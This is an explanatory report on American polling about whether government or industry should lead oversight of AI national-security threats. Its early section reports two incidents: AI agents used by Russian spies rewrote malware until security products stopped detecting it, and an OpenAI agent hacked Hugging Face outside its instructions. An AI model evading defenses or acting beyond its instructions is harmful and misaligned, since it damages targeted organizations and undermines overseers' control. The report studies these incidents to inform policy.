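# Who should handle AI threats to national security: American public opinion and the cases for government-led and industry-led oversight

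## What AI national security threats are and what overseeing them involves

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. The same model can draft a contract, explain how a virus spreads and find a security flaw in a bank's software. Abilities like the last two have made these commercial products a matter of national security, because their misuse, theft or failure could damage the country's defenses or the systems people depend on, or harm a great many people.

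Deciding who should handle these dangers is hard partly because AI companies know the models best, but the federal government is responsible for defending the country. The companies also run the models on computers they control and can see much of what customers do with them.

Four federal bodies do much of the government's work on AI threats to national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal computer systems and helps operators of services such as power grids and hospitals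 defend theirs. The Department of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense since 2025, runs the armed forces, includes the NSA and buys AI for its own use.

Official names are still changing. The federal government now uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the agency's agreements and published tests carry the older name.

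### Five kinds of threat

The threats fall into five kinds: attacks by foreign states that use AI, misuse by criminals or terrorists, theft of AI models, AI agents that act outside their instructions, and dangerous or unlawful use by the US government.

A Russian case shows what a state can do with a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a group of spies used the company's model, Claude, in operations against more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. The group relied on AI agents, which are models that carry out a chain of actions by themselves. Whenever a security product recognized a piece of the group's malware, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognized it. According to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked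 spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026), Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Martin also notes that Anthropic gave no figures for how much misuse it detects overall, so the case is little evidence of how common such misuse is.

Criminals use the same tools to make money. In one case, AI agents did nearly all of the work for hackers whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The hackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.

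The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that hundreds of users asked chatbots questions such as how to make a pathogen airborne, and that some got detailed step-by-step answers. Asking such questions is still far from building a weapon. Anthropic's own cases involve working scientists, one of whose projects would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, but the company does not claim that any of them meant harm. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's findings before their release, goes further and calls them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work. If Weber is right,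 the cases are evidence of the threat from foreign states, and we can learn little from them about terrorists.

Model theft can mean espionage or distillation. In espionage, somebody copies a model's files or the designs behind it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In distillation, a company puts a vast number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This is a normal technique when a developer has permission, and the complaint concerns covert copying on an industrial scale. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026.

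In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). How much China gains from distillation is less certain. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) called the evidence of distillation strong but said distillation was far from the only factor behind China's progress.

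AI agents can also do damage that no attacker intended. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the incident did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. The fault in such a case lies in how the developer trained, instructed or confined the agent, so catching a culprit would not fix it.

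Finally, the US government may itself be the source of the danger, for instance by using AI for unlawful surveillance or by giving a weapon more autonomy than anyone can safely supervise. The closest thing to an example is the breakdown of contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The two sides disagreed about which uses to permit, and their dispute does not prove that the government misused AI.

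Real cases can be hard to classify. In November 2026 Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. The attackers' system watched for fixes to widely used software, worked out from each fix what the flaw had been, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Otto reports that Google's researchers did not attribute the attack to a group or a state. It is therefore unclear whether this was a crime for police and prosecutors to handle or the work of a foreign government, which would be a matter for the intelligence services. The skill behind an attack used to be a clue, but Anthropic's investigators no longer consider it reliable because AI lets individuals run operations that once took a well-funded team.

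Theft can also contribute to misuse. Anthropic says that a distilled copy of a model does not retain the safeguards the developer built into the original. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the copier collects answers that show ability and has no reason to collect refusals.

People who work on national security worry most about enemies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, in a survey for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, put the question to 111 practitioners, 87 percent of them current or former government employees. Misuse by adversaries came first, with 72 percent placing it among their top three threats. Automated disinformation followed with 51 percent, and 39 percent named humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.)

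### The tasks of oversight

Oversight of AI consists of seven tasks: writing rules, testing models, deciding whether to release them, securing them, responding to incidents, enforcing the rules and setting limits on military use. Four kinds of organization could share these tasks: a government agency, the developer, an industry body through which several companies act together, and an independent evaluator, meaning an outside expert organization that is neither a developer nor an agency. Much of the public argument, however, treats oversight as a single job that should go to either the government or the companies.

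If a company trained an AI model to find unreported flaws in software, a hospital could use it to fix its systems, but a gang could also use it to break into them. According to Otto, Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers were exploiting in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025.

Someone must first define how much danger is too much. Congress can do this by law, and an agency can do it through technical standards. NIST, for example, has asked for public comment until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the amount that AI adds to what a person could do without it. A developer can write its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. An industry body could combine several of these policies into a common one. An independent evaluator might draft a standard, but someone else would have to adopt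 it.

Testing is the task that all four could most easily share. The developer has the model and can begin testing during training. CAISI can test it before release if the developer agrees, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The NSA can compare what the model finds with classified knowledge of how foreign services attack. An independent evaluator cannot do that without clearance, but it doesn't sell a product or have to please an administration. An industry body could run the same test on every member's model, which would make the results comparable. The practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed largely agreed that the government currently lacks a dedicated, independent capacity for testing.

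The next decision is whether and how to release the flaw-finding model. The company could open it to everyone, offer it first to hospitals, banks and software makers so they can make repairs, or keep it in-house. At present the developer chooses. An agency could choose instead if Congress gave it the power to license models. Members of an industry body could agree not to release models above a certain level of ability without special precautions, though a member might leave if the agreement became expensive. Evaluators can't stop a release, but they can advise, and a bad report from a respected one would be awkward for the company.

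The developer is mainly responsible for securing the model, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The work includes guarding the model's files, checking who customers are and blocking suspicious requests. But no company can do all of it alone. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's best public model and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the protection weaker. An industry body that passed warnings between companies would help, as would agencies that know which foreign services are behind the accounts. An evaluator could try to break in and report how far it got.

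If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's systems, for example, the developer can cut off the user at once and has the records of what the model did. CISA can warn other hospitals, and the FBI can look for the culprit. If the model acted outside its instructions, though, the developer is investigating itself, and an independent evaluator is most useful in that case. After AI agents broke into real systems in July and August 2026, the three published accounts varied considerably in detail and rigor, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out. They ask what a standard form of disclosure should look like. An agency could require a standard form, or an industry body could make it a condition of membership.

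The four differ most in their powers of enforcement. A developer can ban a customer, an industry body can expel a member, and an evaluator can publish what it found, but only public authorities can fine a company, order it to stop or send somebody to prison. Private penalties do affect people who need the service, but less than one might hope. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a reseller platform that had given virologists covert access to Claude, and the platform was back within days.

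The last task is to limit what the military may do with the model. A model that finds flaws so they can be repaired can also find them for sabotage, and the armed forces will want it for both. Congress can forbid a use, and the president and the Department of War can write rules for the department's own staff. The developer can refuse certain uses in its contract, and an industry body could have all its members refuse the same uses, so that the military could not simply buy from another company. An evaluator could test whether the model respects a limit, but could hardly check what a military unit does with it in secret. Among the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96 percent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 67 percent backed a ban on autonomous cyber operations, and 52 percent backed a ban on AI in mass surveillance.

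### Responsibility, authority, trust and the power to compel

The question of who should handle AI threats can be about responsibility, authority, trust, or the power to compel. Responsibility for a threat means that others expect you to deal with it and will blame you if you fail. Authority is narrower, and means the recognized right to make the decision in a particular task, such as whether a model passed a test. Trust is other people's belief that whoever holds the authority will use it competently and honestly. The power to compel is the ability to make others comply against their will.

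An executive order can give officials responsibility and authority over AI threats without giving them access to the models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, makes three department heads responsible for setting up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA has the authority to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". But developers take part by choice, and the order creates no licensing requirement. If the company with the flaw-finding model declines to show it to the government before release, the director still has to decide whether it is covered but has no means of obtaining it under this order.

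No order can settle whether people trust the government. A person may want it to be responsible for AI threats and still doubt the officials who would do the work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found this doubt even among practitioners, who widely supported guardrails on AI but had "low confidence that institutions are prepared to deliver them".

Oversight is government-led when public bodies set the standards and judge whether companies meet them, and industry-led when the companies, singly or together, do both. Developers may run most of the tests under either arrangement. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its Advanced AI Framework that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. Companies would still do much of the work under this scheme, but they would no longer be the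 only ones judging it.

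## The Gallup finding that government should take the lead

In late 2024, 62 percent of American adults said the government, rather than business, should be mainly responsible for reducing national security threats from AI. Another 34 percent said the two should be equally responsible. These figures come from a survey that the polling company Gallup ran with Telescope, an organization that backs responses to the side effects of new technology, such as job losses from AI.

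According to Gallup (2025), 3,975 adults answered the questions online between November 26 and December 4, 2024. All were members of the probability-based Gallup Panel, which invites people through randomly selected phone numbers and addresses and doesn't let them sign up on their own. Gallup weighted the answers to match the adult population. The margin of error is at most 2.6 percentage points, which gives a range of about 59 to 65 percent for the 62 percent result.

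### Responsibility for five harms

Besides national security threats, Gallup asked about four harms: the spread of false information, data privacy violations, unauthorized use of a person's likeness, and the effects on workers who lose their jobs to AI. For each, respondents could hold the government mostly responsible, business mostly responsible, or both equally responsible.

Seven of the fifteen percentages in the table below come from Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Gallup's article about the survey. The other eight, in italics, were calculated by subtraction. For false information, for example, 88 percent held the government at least partly responsible and 68 percent chose "both equally", which leaves 20 percent for "mostly government" and 12 percent for "mostly business".

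| Harm | Mostly government | Both equally | Mostly business |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security threats | 62% | *34%* | *4%* |
| Spread of false information | *20%* | 68% | *12%* |
| Violations of data privacy | *19%* | 63% | *18%* |
| Unauthorized use of likeness | *19%* | 62% | *19%* |
| Job loss | 16% | 52% | 32% |

The subtraction assumes that everyone counted in the results picked one of the three answers. That is true for job loss, where Gallup reported all three shares and they add up to 100%. Rounding could still make a derived share off by a point. The results also agree with *US adults think businesses have a responsibility over safe AI use*, a summary of the same data by the market research firm EMARKETER, in which businesses are most responsible for job loss and least responsible for national security.

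Most people chose "both equally" for four of the five harms. The exception is national security, where the share answering "mostly government" is at least three times as large as for any other harm. That difference, more than 40 points, is far too big to be sampling error.

In Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*, Maese sums up the public's overall message as "you guys need to figure out a way to work together". That is a fair description of opinion on privacy or false information but a poor one for national security, where only about a third of respondents wanted an equal split.

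### "Responsible" or "should take the lead"

Gallup's article and press release describe the national security result differently. According to the article, 96 percent of respondents hold the government "mostly or partly responsible" for reducing AI threats to national security, including 62 percent who hold it primarily responsible. According to the press release, 96 percent say the government "should handle" the threats, and 62 percent believe that it, "not businesses, should take the lead". Neither the release nor the text of the article quotes the full question, but the article's wording is more reliable because it matches the answer choices.

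The press release makes the 96 percent sound more decisive than it is. That figure includes the 34 percent who gave business an equal share of the responsibility, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone wants the government to do the job. Counted the same way, 38 percent held business at least partly responsible for national security. The method also tends to produce high numbers, because two of the three possible answers count as "at least partly" the government's responsibility, and random answers would average about 67 percent. The 62 percent is more informative, since those people chose the government when they could easily have chosen the middle answer.

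"Take the lead" suggests authority as well as responsibility, but a respondent could hold the government responsible for AI threats and still want companies to test the models. We therefore can't tell from the 62 percent whether people want a federal license for new models, or who they think should decide whether to release them.

It's also unclear whether respondents were saying who is responsible or who should be. "The government is responsible for defense" is a fact about American law as well as an opinion. In Maese's article, businesses "are" responsible in one sentence and "should take" responsibility in another.

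The question's subject was also vague. Gallup defined AI for this study as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which covers far more than frontier models. Half of the respondents said they had not used an AI product in the past week, though 99 percent had used at least one of six common products with AI features, such as navigation apps. Many respondents were probably judging the security risks of a technology they could not easily recognize. They could also have interpreted "national security threats" differently, with some thinking of Russian hackers and others of a stolen AI model. For anyone thinking of unlawful surveillance by the US government, "mostly government" would mean that the government should restrain itself.

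### Small differences between the parties

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about the government's responsibility. The one difference Maese mentions is that Republicans were slightly more likely to want business to take primary responsibility for dealing with job loss. Differences between other demographic groups were also generally small.

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that government should take the lead, even though they were not equally worried. In the same survey, 59 percent of Democrats but only 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on national security over the next five years. The timing of the survey may have contributed to the agreement. Gallup asked its questions between Donald Trump's election and inauguration, when a Republican administration was about to replace a Democratic one, and supporters of either party could picture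 a government they liked.

### Why so many people chose the government

At least three reasons could explain the 62 percent. People may believe that defending the country is the government's job, whatever the technology. They may want the government to regulate AI, or they may distrust AI companies.

The comparison between harms favors the explanation that respondents were applying a general belief about defense. The same people answered about the same technology and chose from the same answers, but the share choosing the government rose steeply only when the harm was a threat to national security.

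Many Americans want more regulation of AI, but that can't easily explain why national security stands out in Gallup's survey. In February 2025, about three months after that survey, 57 percent of voters wanted more government regulation of AI and only 7 percent wanted less, according to the Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025). A year later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people who want regulation presumably want it for privacy and false information too, and only about a fifth of Gallup's respondents chose "mostly government" for those issues.

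Someone who wants strict privacy rules could sensibly answer "both equally", because the government would write the rules and companies would have to follow them. The low shares for the other harms are therefore no evidence against a wish for regulation. But the same reasoning applies to security rules for AI companies, so if a wish for regulation leads people to answer "both equally" on privacy, something else must be leading them to answer "mostly government" on national security.

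The parties differ more on regulation than on responsibility. In the Cicero Institute's poll, 62 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

Distrust of business runs into a similar difficulty as an explanation. In May 2025, Gallup found that 69 percent of adults had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, yet around 80 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey held business at least equally responsible for each of the four other harms. Distrust may even lead people to name business, since those who think a company caused the damage may well want the company to repair it. Job loss is the harm for which the largest share chose "mostly business". Government is also not an obvious alternative for people who distrust business. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 47 percent had little or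 no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively.

The data can therefore separate the belief about defense from the other two explanations, at least as the reason national security is different. They can't show how much a wish for regulation or distrust of business adds to the 62 percent. Some people may accept a company's word about privacy but not about a biological weapon, and totals would not reveal them. A better test would split a sample at random and ask one half about cyberattacks that use AI and the other half about cyberattacks in general. If the government's share were equally high in both halves, AI would have little to do with the answer.

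### Expected attacks and AI weapons

Later Gallup findings show that Americans readily connect AI with foreign enemies. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 percent of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43 percent who thought it very likely. This expectation was common across demographic groups. It fits the idea that people who hear "national security threat" think of a foreign attack and so look to the government, though Gallup did not ask the same people about foreign attacks and about who should take the lead.

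Opinion on whether AI makes the country safer was much more divided. In the 2025 survey, 37 percent said advancing AI would make national security risks better, 41 percent said worse, 15 percent expected a neutral effect and 8 percent didn't know. Adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who did not use AI were more pessimistic. In the 2024 survey, 56 percent expected a negative effect on national security, but the two results don't show that people became more hopeful, because the 2024 question concerned the next five years and had different answer options.

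Holding the government responsible for security also doesn't mean approving of every military use of AI. Thirty-nine percent supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI for conflicts with other countries, while 48 percent were opposed. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Many people apparently support developing these weapons only if other countries do so first.

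Americans were more comfortable with AI in supporting roles. More people expected AI to improve the military's threat detection and intelligence analysis than expected it to make them worse. But for each of the five areas of military operations Gallup asked about, between 20 and 32 percent said they didn't know.

In the Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), conducted in July 2025, 41 percent said AI posed a serious threat to national security, 23 percent said it did not, and 36 percent were not sure. Gallup reported no undecided group in its 2024 figures on responsibility, but some of the 62 percent who said government should take the lead may hold that view only loosely.

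### What may have changed since 2024

Gallup does not appear to have asked the question again. Its June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, described in *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covered AI use, trust, training and the technology's effects on the economy and society. The recent studies in *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's overview of its AI research, don't include a repeat either. Gallup did ask in 2025 who should write rules for AI and test it, but the shares reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* add up to well over 100 percent. People could evidently choose several answers, so the results can't serve as an update of the 62 percent figure.

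The 62 percent figure is two years old, and events since then could have changed it. Reports of Russian spies using Claude, and of cyberattacks that AI carries out from start to finish, make AI look more like a traditional defense issue, which should increase support for government leadership. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face may have had the opposite effect, because the developer was the obvious one to blame. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons gave people a reason to worry about the government.

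According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, while trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent. If distrust of business explains the 62 percent, that figure should have risen since, but a few points of lost trust would make little difference if it mostly reflects a belief about defense.

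People also seem to worry more about human enemies than about AI agents acting on their own, even after the incidents of summer 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. Armies, spies and police have more experience with human enemies, so there is some reason to think a majority would still say government should take the lead.

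In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, listing parts of government separately. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The tech industry was the most common single choice, although the three government options total 61 percent. That total is close to Gallup's 62 percent only by coincidence, since Fox News asked about AI in general, but the split shows that people who favor government oversight can disagree widely about which part of government should provide it.

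## Who Americans want to write the rules and test the models

Polls that name a task, such as writing safety rules or testing models, are a better guide to whom people want to have authority over that task than a question about responsibility. In one survey, government and companies almost tied as rule-makers, while in another the government led by 38 points. Most of the difference comes from how the pollsters designed their questions.

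### Gallup's 2025 survey on rules and tests

In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 adults online, according to Uchida's *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (2025). Vigers and Lall report that 54 percent wanted the US government to create rules for private companies developing AI, 53 percent wanted companies to work together on a shared set of rules, and only 16 percent wanted each company to make its own. For testing before release, 72 percent favored independent experts, 48 percent the government, and 37 percent each company.

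People could choose several answers, so the shares add up to 123 percent for rules and 157 percent for tests. At least 7 percent chose both government rules and a shared industry code, and at least 20 percent wanted both independent experts and the government to test models. The real overlap is probably much larger, because these minimums would be exact only if everyone chose at least one of the two answers.

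Choosing both government and industry is reasonable. Congress could require companies to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, and the companies could agree among themselves on how to do it. At least 21 percent of respondents wanted companies to test their own models but not to write their own rules.

### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organization, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and asked them to choose between positions. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording of the questions. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is the share who favored the larger government role, and the second is the share who preferred the alternative or were opposed. The rest were unsure.

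| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62–24 | 67–23 | 61–25 | 57–25 |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65–22 | 70–19 | 62–24 | 62–22 |
| Support or oppose government testing for security risks | 59–23 | 56–28 | 65–18 | 56–21 |

Before the question on standards, respondents read one argument for each side. The first was that some officials and industry leaders think companies "understand the technology best" and should lead. The second was that others want a stronger government role because the risks could affect the public and national security. Respondents then chose between having the federal government set standards and check compliance, and having companies write their own standards and judge themselves. Sixty-two percent chose the government, coincidentally the same share that considered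 it mainly responsible for handling national security threats in Gallup's 2024 survey.

The question on review included no arguments for or against either option. Respondents chose between letting companies decide whether to submit their most advanced models to the government before release and requiring them to do so. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that most of the poll's policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but this one didn't mention delay or red tape. That omission may have contributed to required review's 43-point lead.

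In the question on testing, the institute told respondents that the federal government was already working with major companies so that government experts could look for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. It added that supporters say this would catch serious dangers early, while critics say it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American development. Support was 59 percent, the lowest among the poll's eight questions on federal oversight, although this question dealt most directly with national security.

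The party pattern may help explain that result. Democrats supported government standards and required review more than Republicans did, but supported government testing less. The testing question described something the current administration was doing, and 94 percent of the Democrats in the poll disapproved of President Trump's performance, so some of them may have been judging the president rather than the idea. But the poll included only about 340 Republicans, so party gaps of this size could also be due to chance.

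### Why the government ties in one survey and leads in the other

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 like both government rules and a shared industry code, 14 want only government rules, and 13 want only the industry code. If they can give several answers, 54 choose the government and 53 choose the companies, as in Gallup's survey. The 40 who like both count on each side, so they don't affect the gap. If they can give only one answer and three-quarters of those 40 pick the government, it leads by 44 to 23 without anyone changing their mind.

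The number of answers allowed can't fully explain the 62 percent the AI Policy Institute found for the government. In this example the government could never get more than 54 percent, because anyone who preferred it would already have chosen it in the first version. Likely voters in 2026 may have thought differently from adults in 2025, but the company option had probably also become less attractive.

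Gallup asked about a code that companies would write together, and about half of respondents liked it. The AI Policy Institute's industry option had companies write their own standards and grade themselves, which is closer to the Gallup answer that only 16 percent chose. In the institute's survey, people who like industry codes but don't trust a company to grade itself could choose only the government or "not sure". The institute also didn't offer independent experts, the most popular testers in Gallup's survey, so people who prefer them had the same two choices.

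Two Fox News polls also found near ties. The December 2025 poll split government into three options, and the tech industry came first with 28 percent. When voters rated each body separately in May 2026, 54 percent thought the tech industry should have "a great deal of responsibility" for regulating AI, 51 percent thought the federal government should, and 39 percent thought state governments should (Fox News, 2026). The industry's three-point lead over the federal government is too small to mean much, and the question was about responsibility, not authority.

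### Independent standards and more regulation

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of respondents supported requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. "Requiring" suggests a law, and "independent" suggests that somebody other than the developer writes the standards. But the question didn't name a regulator, so people who want a federal regulator and people who want to keep politicians out of it could both agree, and the result doesn't show that 86 percent want the government to lead.

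In a June 2026 poll by the survey company Verasight, 89 percent of respondents supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80 percent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). These roles are compatible because an outside expert can examine a model and an official can act on the findings.

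People were less certain when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety. The government still led but no longer had a majority, with 49 percent choosing it, 16 percent choosing the companies, and 35 percent not sure. Many people seem to support a power to block dangerous models without having decided whose judgment should count when the danger is disputed.

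Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) also found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. Two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested whether such support survives counterarguments. Its 1,202 adult respondents read five arguments for compulsory testing and five against. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found each opposing argument convincing, including 64 percent for the argument that the private sector can move faster and that the government might not test any better. In the end, however, 79 percent favored compulsory testing, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats.

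So the support does not depend on people having heard only one side. But the proposal covered AI that makes decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment, not cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also let either the government or a government-verified third party run the tests, so the 79 percent figure can't show which of the two people preferred.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "(too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" was 65 percent in February and March 2026 and 68 percent in June and July, a change small enough to be sampling error. In the second wave, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans gave this answer. The question didn't cover what the government should do, so someone who answered "too little" might want a federal license for new models, or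 only a law that makes companies hire outside testers.

In the first wave, Annenberg also asked whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were unsure. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute were more open to combining the two. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20 percent would let states set their own rules without that condition, and only 16 percent would bar states from regulating it.

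### Slower development and competition with China

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Seventy-nine percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats chose the rules. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 80 percent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

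But many Americans want slower AI development anyway. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent of adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. These people may see delay as a benefit of regulation, and the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" doesn't measure how much they would give up for it.

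Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback, because most Americans want their country to be ahead. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) describes a March poll in which 43 percent thought limited regulation of AI companies was the bigger risk, 33 percent thought the bigger risk was strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead, and 23 percent were not sure.

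The lead for regulation was therefore 10 points, compared with 71 points in Gallup's question about speed. Napolitan's question mentioned China, but it also asked about "strict" regulation, while Gallup's asked only about maintaining rules. Still, naming a rival that might win probably had some effect. Republicans were no more worried than Democrats about strict rules helping China. Among Republicans, 48 percent considered limited regulation the greater risk, compared with 42 percent of Democrats.

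Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, found a similar contrast within one survey in spring 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86 percent of respondents rated trust and verification important even if that meant slower innovation. But only 49 percent favored international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work), while 41 percent wanted the US to keep full control over its own course. Republicans were the only group to prefer national control.

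That question concerned foreign governments, so it can't show how many people would choose American companies over American regulators. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that the difference affects people's answers. When the institute asked about shared international safety standards and warned that China might carry on without restrictions, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent opposed. That question did not involve required review. When the institute asked whether the US government should focus on safety review or on helping companies innovate and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", respondents chose review by 69 to 19 percent. In the second question, the institute also listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the dangers that a review might catch, which presumably made review easier to choose.

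Competition with China also ranks fairly low when people rate several goals separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, asked about the effects of a pause in AI development. A third of Americans said more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem, and 40 percent said the same about the United States losing technological or military dominance.

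### Sponsors and samples

A survey's sponsor can influence the result through the questions it asks and the options it leaves out. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but it also tries to persuade. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes part of the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need". The table below compares the main surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | Sponsor |
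|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | 3,128 adults | Probability-based panel | Cosponsor wants the US to lead in technology |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Opt-in web panels | Advocates action on AI risks |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Random phone numbers | University |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Random selection from a voter file | News organization, using a Democratic and a Republican firm |
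| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 1,330 adults, then 1,320 | Probability-based panel | University research center |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Random addresses, random texts and online targeting | Survey company |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 1,202 adults | Opt-in web panels | University program |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Online | News service |

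The table's entry for how Quinnipiac recruited respondents is based on its usual method. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used random-digit dialing and live interviewers in July. Two sponsors outside the table also have a stake in the answers. Navigator is a progressive polling project that publishes advice on political messages. Fathom wants independent experts to have a bigger role in AI oversight, and it recommends this in its own poll.

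Opt-in panels are cheaper than random samples, but people who sign up to answer surveys may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting doesn't fix. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. In 2023 it also had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This is only modestly reassuring, because YouGov also relies mainly on people who choose to join its panel.

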